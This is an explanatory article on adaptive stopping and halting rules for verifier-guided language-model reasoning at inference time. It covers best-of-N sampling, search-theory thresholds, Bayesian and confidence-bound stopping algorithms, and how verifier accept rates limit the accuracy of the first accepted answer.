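# When to stop: adaptive stopping and halting rules for verifier-guided reasoning at inference time

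## What decides when a verifier-guided system stops?

A language model generates answers with some randomness, so it can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. To raise accuracy without retraining the model, developers let it try a question many times, or revise one attempt repeatedly, and have a second component judge the results. The model is called the generator and the second component the verifier. Each complete answer is a candidate, producing one is a draw, and the number the verifier gives a candidate is its score. Researchers call this practice test-time or inference-time scaling because the extra computation happens while the model is answering rather than during training.

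Every verifier-guided system needs a stopping rule, which determines whether it continues or stops. In the simplest case, fixed best-of-N, the system draws a preset number N of candidates, whatever their scores, and returns the one with the highest score. In adaptive best-of-N, it draws candidates one at a time or in batches and uses the results so far to decide whether to draw more. How well either method works depends on how much the verifier's scores reveal about an answer, which varies considerably between verifiers.

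### Kinds of verifier

The usual verifier for computer programs is a set of unit tests, which run the program on prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program that passes can still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. One model's program, which was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

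Proof checkers are much stricter. A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so any proof it accepts is correct. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an "oracle" for that reason. The weak point is the earlier step, in which a person or a model translates the question from ordinary language into the formal one. If the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study on graduate-level analysis in which 19% of the formal statements from a leading translation system differed in meaning from the originals.

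Most questions come with neither tests nor a formal statement, so the verifier is itself a model. An outcome reward model reads a whole answer and returns one score, typically an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and the system combines the step scores into one, often by taking the lowest. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds across 14 subject areas and found no general advantage for scoring steps. This is partly because the training data labels every step after the first error as wrong, so an answer that contains a slip and then recovers from it gets a low score even though its conclusion is right.

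A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to judge answers without any special training. This is convenient, but the scores are fairly coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when standard judges compared two attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they gave both the same score 27% of the time. Judges can also be lenient. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested eight judges on answers to the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500, all written by the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so a second judge will often repeat the first one's mistake.

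### One question through the loop

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early verifier-guided system. They collected 8,500 school-level word problems, known as GSM8K, and trained versions of GPT-3 to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on these labeled solutions. For a new problem, they drew 100 candidates and returned the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N with a fixed N. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator without one.

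One of their problems is to find how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms a day each. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, so the answer is 21 times 7, or 147 kilograms. The models without a verifier got this wrong. One counted a single dog of each breed and got 56. Another multiplied the two bulldogs by seven days, left out how much a bulldog eats, and got 49.

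Suppose an adaptive system answers this question using a first-accept rule, which returns the first candidate whose score reaches a threshold, here 0.8. The first draw gives 56, which the verifier scores at 0.62, so the system draws again. The second draw gives 49 and scores 0.30. The third gives 147 and scores 0.91, so the system returns it after 3 draws, where the fixed rule would have made 100. Other adaptive rules repeat this loop but decide differently when to stop. Some use no verifier and check for agreement among the answers instead. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) points out that a score can end the search after a single draw, while a rule that waits for one answer to lead by m votes needs at least m draws.

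The problem of when to stop sampling is much older than language models. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, studied it during the Second World War to make industrial quality control cheaper, and published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). A second article from that year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), describes the general plan, which is to choose a tolerable risk for each kind of wrong decision and then collect cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, among tests with the same error risks, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average. Economists studied the problem in terms of the cost of searching. In Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), a searcher pays a fee to open each closed box and keeps the best reward found.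 If all the boxes are alike, the best policy is to continue until a reward exceeds a "reservation price", the value at which the expected gain from one more box equals the fee. The threshold in a first-accept rule plays a similar role, but a score is only a hint about whether the candidate is correct, whereas opening a box reveals its reward.

### Four decisions

In the kennel example, the system decides only when to stop drawing candidates. It observes the candidates so far and their scores, but not whether any of them is correct or what the next draw would bring. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) considers a system with a noisy score that takes few resources to compute and a correctness check that takes many, and identifies two unknowns for each question: the distribution of scores that the generator's candidates will get, and the probability that a candidate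 with a given score is correct. Both vary from one question to the next, so any fixed number of draws will be too many for easy questions or too few for hard ones.

A system can also abandon a bad attempt partway through, which is called early rejection, because a long chain of reasoning takes a lot of compute. It bases this decision on a score for the part written so far. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues already produced such a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). In one of their examples, the score of a correct solution starts out uncertain and rises only as the solution proceeds. The system cannot observe the rest of the attempt, which may recover from a poor start or go wrong in the last line after a good one.

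Other systems keep one answer and revise it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, and calls drawing independent answers parallel scaling. A sequential system must decide when to stop based on the successive versions, their scores, and whether the last revision changed anything, without knowing whether the next revision would fix an error or break a correct answer. Each version also builds on the one before and can repeat its mistakes, so agreement among successive versions is probably weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent draws.

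Finally, a system can give up without an answer. Under a first-accept rule, this means the verifier has rejected every answer so far. The rejections alone don't show whether the generator is unable to solve the question, has been unlucky, or has produced correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected. Hopeless questions are fairly common. In a set of 128 mathematics problems with 10,000 samples each, Iyengar counted 44 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, almost never solved.

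Theorists sometimes leave out the decision to give up. Dughmi and colleagues consider only questions that the generator has some chance of solving, and let a policy stop only on a verified answer, so it would never stop on an unsolvable question. Stroebl and colleagues studied how many attempts to allow when each wrong program that passes the tests is penalized but computation is not. With a penalty four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

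### Two ways to stop badly

A rule can stop too late or too early. Wasted compute is the draws, steps or revisions made after the system could already have returned its final answer. A premature stop occurs when the system returns a wrong answer but would have returned a correct one if it had continued. In the kennel example, a threshold of 0.6 would have caused a premature stop on the first draw, at 56 kilograms. A threshold of 0.95 would have discarded the first 147, and if a fourth draw had given 147 again with a score of 0.96, that draw would have been wasted.

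For a single candidate under a first-accept rule there are four possible outcomes:

| | Score reaches the threshold: the system stops | Score falls short: the system continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | The user gets a correct answer | The system discards a correct answer, and further draws are wasted compute if they only find it again |
| **Candidate is wrong** | The user gets a wrong answer; a premature stop if continuing would have brought a correct one | The system rightly keeps looking |

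Lowering the acceptance threshold lets the system stop at some correct candidates it would have discarded, which saves compute, but it also lets the system stop at more wrong ones. Only a verifier that scored every correct candidate above every wrong one would avoid this tradeoff. For any other verifier, the best threshold depends on how much compute it takes to draw another candidate and how much harm a wrong answer does.

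When the budget is small, rejecting a correct answer can leave a problem unsolved as well as waste compute. Iyengar tested an agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using a language model to score its patches. With one attempt per issue and no verifier, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. When the system submitted only patches that scored at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

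Stopping early can also save less than the kennel example suggests. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping each problem at its first accepted program gave about the same success as using the whole budget, and used 5 to 25% less of it. For most of the problems, no generator found a solution, and on an unsolved problem the system seldom gets an accepted program, so it usually uses the whole budget.

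### Accept rates, precision and calibration

At a given threshold, a verifier has a true accept rate, which is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and a false accept rate, which is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates are correct. If the verifier accepts 36 of the correct candidates and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, its true accept rate is 36/40, or 90%, and its false accept rate is 12/60, or 20%. A user who sees only accepted answers cares more about precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In this example, precision is 36/48, or 75%.

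A verifier's false accept rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) can rise along with its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct). Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass HumanEval's tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. Iyengar found, on the same benchmark, that the tests' false accept rate rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, and 10% of the wrong ones pass, then 8 of the 28 accepted programs are wrong and precision is 71%. If a strong model writes 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and 30% of the wrong ones pass, then 3 of the 93 accepted programs are wrong and precision is 97%. A precision figure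 therefore applies only to a particular combination of verifier, generator and set of questions.

A verifier is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the answers are correct. If it scores 100 candidates at 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the verifier is overconfident at that score, and a developer who sets the threshold at 0.8, expecting at least 80% of accepted answers to be correct, may well get fewer. Calibration alone doesn't make a verifier useful for stopping. If 40% of candidates are correct and the verifier scores every candidate at 0.4, it is perfectly calibrated but gives the system no reason to stop at one candidate rather than another.

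## How high should a score be before sampling stops?

The threshold of 0.8 in the kennel example was arbitrary. Search theory gives a way to calculate a threshold from the penalty for each draw. Suppose an answer's score equals its value to the user, and each draw carries a penalty c in the same units. The payoff is then the best score found, minus c for every draw made. Treating the score as the true value simplifies the calculation, but real verifiers are noisy and need a corrected threshold, because the highest of many scores tends to overstate the quality of the answer that got it.

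### The threshold when the distribution is known

In Weitzman's search problem, a searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes that differ in price, in how long they take to open and in the rewards they may hold. Drawing repeatedly from one generator on one question is the simplest case, because all the boxes are identical and Pandora only has to decide when to stop.

Suppose the best score so far is y. If another draw scores v, it adds v − y when it beats the old best and nothing otherwise, since the system can still return the earlier candidate. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore E[max(v − y, 0)], which shrinks as y rises. Weitzman's reservation price, which serves here as the threshold τ, is the value of y at which this gain equals the price:

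E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

The system only needs to consider one extra draw at a time, even though it could make several. The best score so far never falls, so the expected gain from another draw never rises, and if a draw isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later.

The threshold τ also equals the expected payoff of the whole search, V. After one draw, the system can either keep the score v or start again with expected payoff V, so V = E[max(v, V)] − c. Subtracting V from both sides gives E[max(v − V, 0)] = c, which is the equation for τ. The rule therefore accepts any score at least as high as the expected payoff of starting over.

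Past draws don't change τ. If the distribution is known and the draws are independent, twelve poor scores in a row carry no information about the thirteenth, and the compute spent on them can't be recovered. A system that lowers its threshold after a run of poor scores will do worse on average than one that keeps it fixed. The same threshold holds when the number of draws is capped, except that a system that reaches the cap has to return its best candidate so far.

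Only the upper end of the score distribution affects the threshold τ. If τ is 0.8, lowering every score of 0.3 to 0.1 has no effect, but spreading out the scores above 0.8 raises τ because a lucky draw is then worth more. Weitzman also works out the case where a box holds a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, which fits a pass-or-fail verifier such as a set of unit tests. The threshold is then R − c/p. If a pass is worth R = 1 and a draw costs c = 0.02, the threshold is negative for any question that the generator passes less than once in 50 tries, so the system should not draw at all.

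### A worked example

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.02. A draw exceeds τ with probability 1 − τ, and draws that exceed it do so by (1 − τ)/2 on average. The expected gain from a draw is therefore (1 − τ)²/2, which equals c when τ is 0.8. One draw in five reaches 0.8, so the system makes 5 draws on average, and subtracting c for each draw takes 0.10 off the final score. Accepted scores average 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after the subtraction, equal to τ.

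With fixed best-of-N, the highest score averages N/(N + 1). The best choice is N = 6, which gives 6/7 − 0.12, or about 0.737. The adaptive rule makes fewer draws on average and still gets a higher score, because it stops when the first draw is good and keeps drawing when the early draws are bad. The number of draws therefore varies a lot, and about one search in nine takes more than ten.

| Price of a draw | Threshold | Average draws | Payoff | Best fixed N | Payoff with fixed N |
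|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.510 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.737 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 13 | 0.864 |

A fixed rule needs nine draws to average 0.90, and the adaptive rule saves four of them, or 44%. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) shows that, for evenly spread scores, drawing one candidate at a time saves a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) of the draws at the same average score as best-of-N. This saving approaches half as N grows but never reaches it.

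### Scores that mean the same thing on every prompt

A developer seldom knows the distribution of scores for a prompt. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) plotted the scores of several open models and found distributions that were smooth but often skewed, some with more than one peak. When the distribution is unknown, past draws matter, because a run of low scores suggests that the prompt generally yields low scores and that the threshold should be lowered. Weitzman left this kind of learning out of his model. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later showed that a threshold rule stays optimal for a large class of ways of learning, although the threshold changes as the search goes on.

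Scores also may not be comparable across prompts. Reward models for open-ended answers are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the ranking of its answers. If the scores on one prompt cluster around −2 and on another around 5, a threshold of 3 will almost never stop sampling on the first and will stop it at once on the second. A penalty of 0.02 per draw has no fixed meaning either.

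Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, rescale the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons. It turns two scores a and b into the probability that people prefer the first answer, e^a / (e^a + e^b), which depends only on the difference between them. For each prompt they define a benchmark κ, the score that only 1% of the generator's answers would beat, and replace each score v with

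min(2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1)

An answer that scores at or above the benchmark gets a value of 1. The value falls to 0.76 at half a point below the benchmark, 0.54 at one point below and 0.24 at two points below. The paper calls this value an acceptance rate and interprets it as roughly the chance that a user would accept the answer. It is a rescaled score and is unrelated to a verifier's true and false accept rates.

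Jacobson and colleagues consider the Bradley-Terry rescaling a heuristic and use percentiles instead. A candidate's percentile is the probability that a fresh draw would score lower, so on every prompt the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the worked example. Percentiles don't depend on the reward model's units, so doubling every score would change the Bradley-Terry values but not the percentiles. However, percentiles don't show how much better one answer is than another. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the system keeps sampling until it finds an answer in the top fifth, even on a prompt where all the answers are about equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry rescaling, answers within 0.1 of the benchmark all get at least 0.95, so the system can stop almost immediately on such a prompt. For mathematics and code, where scores are comparable across prompts, Jacobson and colleagues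 note that leaving the scores alone maximizes average accuracy.

### Learning the threshold while drawing

After a handful of draws any estimate of τ is rough, and errors in the two directions have different effects. If the estimate is too low, the system stops and never finds out. If it is too high, the system makes another draw, which costs c but also improves the estimate. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare the best score with an upper confidence bound on τ, a value that τ is unlikely to exceed. They take the idea from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machine pays best while playing. The algorithm works as follows:

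1. Draw a minimum number of candidates and score them.
2. Take the exponential e^r of each score r and fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median. The threshold depends only on the upper tail, so the lower half can be ignored.
3. Put a margin of error around the fitted scale. The margin shrinks as the draws accumulate.
4. Estimate the benchmark κ from the low end of the margin.
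5. Rescale the scores against κ. Then solve the threshold equation for the price c, using the high end of the margin to describe future draws.
6. Stop if the best candidate's rescaled score reaches the threshold. Otherwise draw one more and return to step 2.

One processor core can redo the threshold calculation more than 100 times a second, so nearly all the computation goes into generating and scoring answers.

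The theoretical guarantee is fairly loose. Kalayci and colleagues proved it for scores that follow an exponential distribution. If the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with a searcher who knows the distribution is at most on the order of the average score, up to logarithmic factors. The version for language models uses simpler margins of error, and they do not prove that its bounds are valid, so the support for it comes from experiments.

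The experiments used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and 100 from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each wrote 960 answers to every prompt. Two reward models scored the answers, and the researchers replayed them in 100 random orders. When each draw reduced the payoff by a set amount, the algorithm's payoff matched or beat that of the best fixed N for the generator in nearly all cases, without requiring anyone to find that N first. At equal average budgets, the algorithm's answers outscored those of best-of-N a little over half the time, about 54% in most settings.

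The paper's main result comes from a variant without a price. The developer sets a target for the rescaled score, say 0.9, and the system stops when it estimates that its best candidate has reached it. For each prompt, the researchers compared this rule with the fixed N that reached the same average rescaled score. At targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive rule used 15 to 35% fewer generations for equal reward. This is a demanding comparison because the fixed rule is given the right N for each prompt, which a developer wouldn't know. The savings grew as the target rose but shrank again close to 1, where the system tended to run out of stored answers.

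A system that has to estimate the distribution loses much of the possible saving. Jacobson and colleagues ran simulations on the same two prompt collections, with the same four generators and three reward models, and let the system draw at most two batches. At the quality of best-of-40, a system given the true distributions saved 25% of the draws, while one that had to estimate them saved 10%, even after a correction learned from other prompts. Without the correction, the exponential fit tends to overrate the best draw so far, so the system stops too early.

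### Equal reward is not equal correctness

None of these experiments measured whether an answer was correct. AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF prompts mostly have no single right answer, and "equal reward" means two rules got the same average score from a reward model. If the reward model has a weakness, both rules can return answers that exploit it. Pushing for a higher score can also make the answers worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, best-of-N has a single best value of N, after which every draw does harm.

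Even when the scores are accurate, two stopping rules with the same average score can differ in how often they return correct answers. In the worked example, best-of-9 and the threshold rule both return an average score of 0.90. The threshold rule never returns a score below 0.8, while best-of-9 does so 13% of the time. But best-of-9 returns a score above 0.95 in 37% of cases, against 25% for the threshold rule. If only answers above 0.95 are correct, the threshold rule saves four of the nine draws on average but returns fewer correct answers. If all answers above 0.8 are correct, it uses fewer draws and is more accurate. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how correctness varies with the score, which the average score doesn't show.

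### BEACON's Bayesian rule

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, take a Bayesian approach to the unknown score distribution and also measure correctness. They assume that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the system has to learn its mean and variance. The prior is a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, a standard choice because a simple formula updates it with each new score. They use the "non-informative" settings associated with the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which build in no expectation about the scores, so the system has to make three draws before it can predict anything.

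With these settings, after k draws with average m and standard deviation s, BEACON predicts the next score with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The curve has k − 1 degrees of freedom, center m and scale σ = s√(1 + 1/k). Its tails are heaviest when there have been few draws, which makes extreme scores more probable. To keep a single very low-scoring answer from inflating σ, BEACON replaces any score in the lowest 1% of its prediction with the current average when it updates.

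The system then needs only m, σ and the best score so far. It calculates how many σ the best score lies above m, looks up an index for that number in a table, and continues sampling while the index exceeds c/σ. The table is necessary because a draw now has two uses. It may beat the best score, and it shows what later draws are likely to score. Looking only one step ahead would miss the second use, so the table is computed backward from the maximum number of draws, which is 32 in the main experiments.

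Wan and colleagues illustrate the rule with two sets of opening scores, (0.92, 0.90, 0.91) and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.85). In both, the best score is a little under one σ above the average. But σ is about 0.01 in the first set and 0.8 in the second, so the expected improvement from the next draw is roughly 0.005 in the first and 0.32 in the second. With their default threshold of 0.1 for expected improvement, the system stops in the first case and continues in the second.

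They compared BEACON with best-of-32 on 120 competition-style mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. With Nvidia's Nemotron reward model as the verifier, the results were:

| Generator | Mathematics accuracy, best-of-32 | Mathematics accuracy, BEACON (average draws) | AlpacaEval win rate, best-of-32 | AlpacaEval win rate, BEACON (average draws) |
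|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% (15.8) | 25.0% | 23.5% (14.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% (6.5) | 36.0% | 33.5% (7.8) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% (5.0) | 94.0% | 92.8% (4.0) |

The differences in mathematics are about one problem each, too small to show which method is better. The win rates fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points. BEACON's savings of 50 to 88% aren't comparable with the 15 to 35% of Kalayci and colleagues, because BEACON accepted slightly lower scores than best-of-32, and 32 draws may have been far more than the stronger generators needed. The savings also depend on the chosen penalty per draw. In another BEACON test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 cut the average number of draws from 28.4 to 4.1 and accuracy from 54.2% to 47.8%.

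The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the wrong answers to a hard question all score almost exactly 0.1 and the right ones, one in ten, score 0.9. The first three draws have a 73% chance of all being wrong. If they are, BEACON will measure almost no spread in the scores and stop, even though another draw would raise the best score by 0.08 on average, four times the 0.02 needed to justify it. A verifier that separates right answers from wrong ones very well produces scores like these, so BEACON could do badly with it. Wan and colleagues argue that scores are roughly normal in practice, which is more plausible for reward models that grade style and helpfulness than for tests that a program passes or fails.

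### Stopping when one answer is clearly ahead

A system can also use the verifier's confidence to decide when to stop, without modelling the scores. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, does this when judging whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is conflicting. The generator, Llama 3.2 3B, reads a claim with its evidence and writes a justification and a label. A fine-tuned copy of the same model scores how well the justification supports the label. The system keeps the best score for each label and stops when the leading label is at least 0.15 ahead of the next, after at least three valid attempts. If only one label has appeared, it waits for five before stopping. It makes at most 15 attempts and returns the label with the highest score.

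One claim in the thesis is that the US Congressional Budget Office concluded that the Affordable Care Act would lead to the loss of more than 800,000 jobs. The figure in the evidence is 800,000, without the "more than". Three attempts labeled the claim conflicting, refuted and supported, with scores of 0.987, 0.153 and 0.043. The top score is 0.83 above the second, so the rule stops sampling and returns "conflicting", which is the correct label.

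On 2,495 numerical claims from the QuanTemp dataset, the rule cut the average number of attempts from 15 to 9.2 and the time per claim from 28.4 to 16.5 seconds. Accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.3%. On 200 political claims from ClaimDecomp, it averaged 7.2 attempts, and accuracy rose from 42.0% to 42.5%, a difference of one claim.

The averages hide a split on QuanTemp, where 1,299 claims needed five valid attempts or fewer, 1,110 ran to the limit of 15, and only 86 stopped in between. So when no label had a large enough lead after five attempts, more attempts seldom produced one. This may be because each label's best score can only rise, so the scores of two competing labels both move toward the top of the scale and the gap between them narrows. A rule that weighed the expected benefit of each attempt against the compute it uses could judge whether to make those last ten attempts. The margin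 rule can't, because it doesn't estimate what another attempt would bring. It also treats a lead of 0.95 over 0.80 the same as a lead of 0.30 over 0.15, although the scores in the second case indicate little confidence in either label.

### Independent draws and known costs

The threshold equation, the upper-confidence-bound algorithm and BEACON all treat draws as independent samples from one distribution. Sampling a model repeatedly with the same prompt and settings meets this condition, even if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, because the mistake is then part of the distribution. The condition fails if the generator is given its earlier attempts or if the settings change between draws. Prakash, for example, varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, between 0.30 and 0.70. The margin rule doesn't formally assume independence, but it also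 has no guarantee.

The priced rules also need a value for c, in the same units as the score. Wan and colleagues suggest basing it on actual costs. For example, if a draw costs one cent, setting c to 0.1 means the developer would pay one cent for a tenth of a point. The cost has to include verification, which took 12 of the 28 seconds per claim when Prakash's system made all 15 attempts. The cost of a draw varies with the length of the answer, but using the average is fine as long as it stays steady.

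Some developers have a fixed budget rather than a price per draw. Raman and colleagues divide a budget among a batch of prompts by drawing a few answers to each, estimating the score distributions, and giving each remaining draw to the prompt where it should raise the best score most. In their example, the generator passes one prompt 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Giving each prompt 25 draws yields at least one pass on an average of 1.72 prompts. Giving each prompt ten draws first, and then moving the remaining 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a pass, raises that average to 1.87.

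The delay from each draw can also change while the system is running, because it depends on how busy the server is. Drawing one candidate at a time saves compute but makes the user wait longer. BEACON can draw in batches of eight, which made it 2.85 times as fast in one test but raised the average number of draws from 15.8 to 19.4. Jacobson and colleagues use the time taken by a first batch to predict the delay from a second, and lower the threshold when the server is slow. In their simulations, when a second of waiting counted as much as ten draws and large batches took no longer than small ones, adaptive stopping reduced the weighted total of draws and waiting time by only 0.5% at the quality of best-of-40. When a second counted as much as 100 draws and waiting time grew in proportion to batch size, the reduction was 28%, compared with 10% for a rule that ignored the measured delay.

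## How often is the first accepted answer right?

The thresholds above are set to achieve a high score, but the user wants a correct answer. Under a first-accept rule, three numbers determine how often the user gets one: the probability p that a candidate is correct, and the verifier's true accept rate t and false accept rate f at the chosen threshold. We first assume that all three describe a single question and that the draws are independent.

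### The formula and its ceiling

Each draw has three possible results. With probability a = tp, the candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it. With probability f(1 − p), the candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Otherwise the system draws again. The probability of stopping at any given draw is therefore

s = a + f(1 − p)

To return a correct answer at draw k, the system has to reject k − 1 candidates and then accept a correct one, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities over the first N draws gives

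P(correct answer within N draws) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision on this question, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the system accepts an answer within N draws, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Extra draws only increase the chance that the system returns an answer, so accuracy can't rise above a/s, whatever the budget.

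The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the generator's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. Suppose p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The generator's odds are 1 to 9 and t/f is 18, so the odds after acceptance are 2 to 1, which puts the ceiling at 67%. To raise the ceiling to 90% with the same p and t, f would have to fall to about 0.011. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyze the same rule under the name "accept-if-correct". With no limit on draws, their result amounts to an accuracy gain of p(1 − p)(t − f)/s over a single unverified draw, using 1/s draws on average. The gain is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (t = f).

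Iyengar derives the same formula from a different rule in an October 2026 paper on SPLIT, a method for dividing a compute budget between generating and verifying. The system makes all N draws and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1, so that picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as picking the accepted candidate that arrives first. For a candidate arriving at time u to be correct and submitted, it must be correct and accepted, which has probability a, and none of the other N − 1 candidates can be both accepted and earlier, which has probability (1 − su)^(N−1). Averaging over u and adding up the N candidates gives (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). So if a verifier only accepts or rejects, a system gains nothing by drawing past the first acceptance and then choosing among the accepted candidates at random.

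False acceptances do little harm when the budget is small. Iyengar shows that they lower success by at most N times the false accept rate, compared with a verifier that has the same t but never accepts a wrong answer. On the question with p = 0.1, the loss is 0.4 percentage points within 2 draws but 22 points within 20. A trial with few draws can therefore make a verifier that accepts wrong answers look almost perfect.

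Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect by corrupting a verifier. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and 20.9% of the answers were correct. Choosing with a perfect verifier gave 77.2% accuracy, because some questions had no correct answer among the 32. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts at random (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), and to 28.7% when he flipped 30%.

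If every question had p = 0.209, the formula would give a ceiling of 70% at the 10% flip rate, well above the measured 53.1%. The measured figure is lower because questions differ in difficulty. The ceiling rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Using an average p in the formula therefore overestimates the ceiling.

### Late acceptances come mostly from hard questions

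On any one question, an answer accepted at draw 20 is as likely to be correct as an answer accepted at draw 1. Across a mix of questions this is no longer true. Take two types of question, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 for both. On the easier type p is 0.1, so the system stops with probability 0.135 at each draw and the ceiling is 67%. On the harder type p is 0.01, the system stops with probability 0.0585, and the ceiling is 15%. The system answers the easier questions sooner, so the harder ones make up a growing share of what remains. Starting from an equal mix:

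| Draw | Share of unanswered questions that are hard | Share of answers accepted at this draw that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 58% | 47% |
| 10 | 68% | 42% |
| 20 | 83% | 32% |
| 40 | 96% | 19% |

The number of draws before an acceptance is therefore evidence about whether the answer is right, and a plain first-accept rule ignores it. The table assumes that the verifier treats both types of question alike, which real verifiers may not do. Iyengar found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Precision will fall more slowly than in the table if a verifier is better at rejecting wrong answers to hard questions than to easy ones, and faster if it is worse.

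Whether the decline matters depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer counts the same as no answer, another draw never lowers the expected score. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and giving up scores 0, with no penalty for extra draws, then another draw raises the expected score only if an answer accepted at that draw would be correct more than λ/(1 + λ) of the time. For λ = 1 this threshold is 50%, so the system in the example should give up after two draws. For λ = 0.5 it is 33%, and the limit is 18 draws. For λ = 4 it is 80%, and the system shouldn't attempt these questions. If there were only one type of question, precision would be the same at every draw, and the best limit would be zero or infinity.

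A system that stops at the first accepted answer can use the draws it saves on questions that are still unanswered. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, this raised success by an average of 0.56 points over a fixed plan with the same total budget, but the tests there seldom accept a wrong program. With a more lenient verifier, moving draws to the hardest questions would probably produce many wrong answers too.

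### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) measured these effects on code, using HumanEval and a similar set of short Python tasks called MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, and the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether a program was really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models are now dated. They include CodeGen, Vicuna, Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models, and the strongest is GPT-4o.

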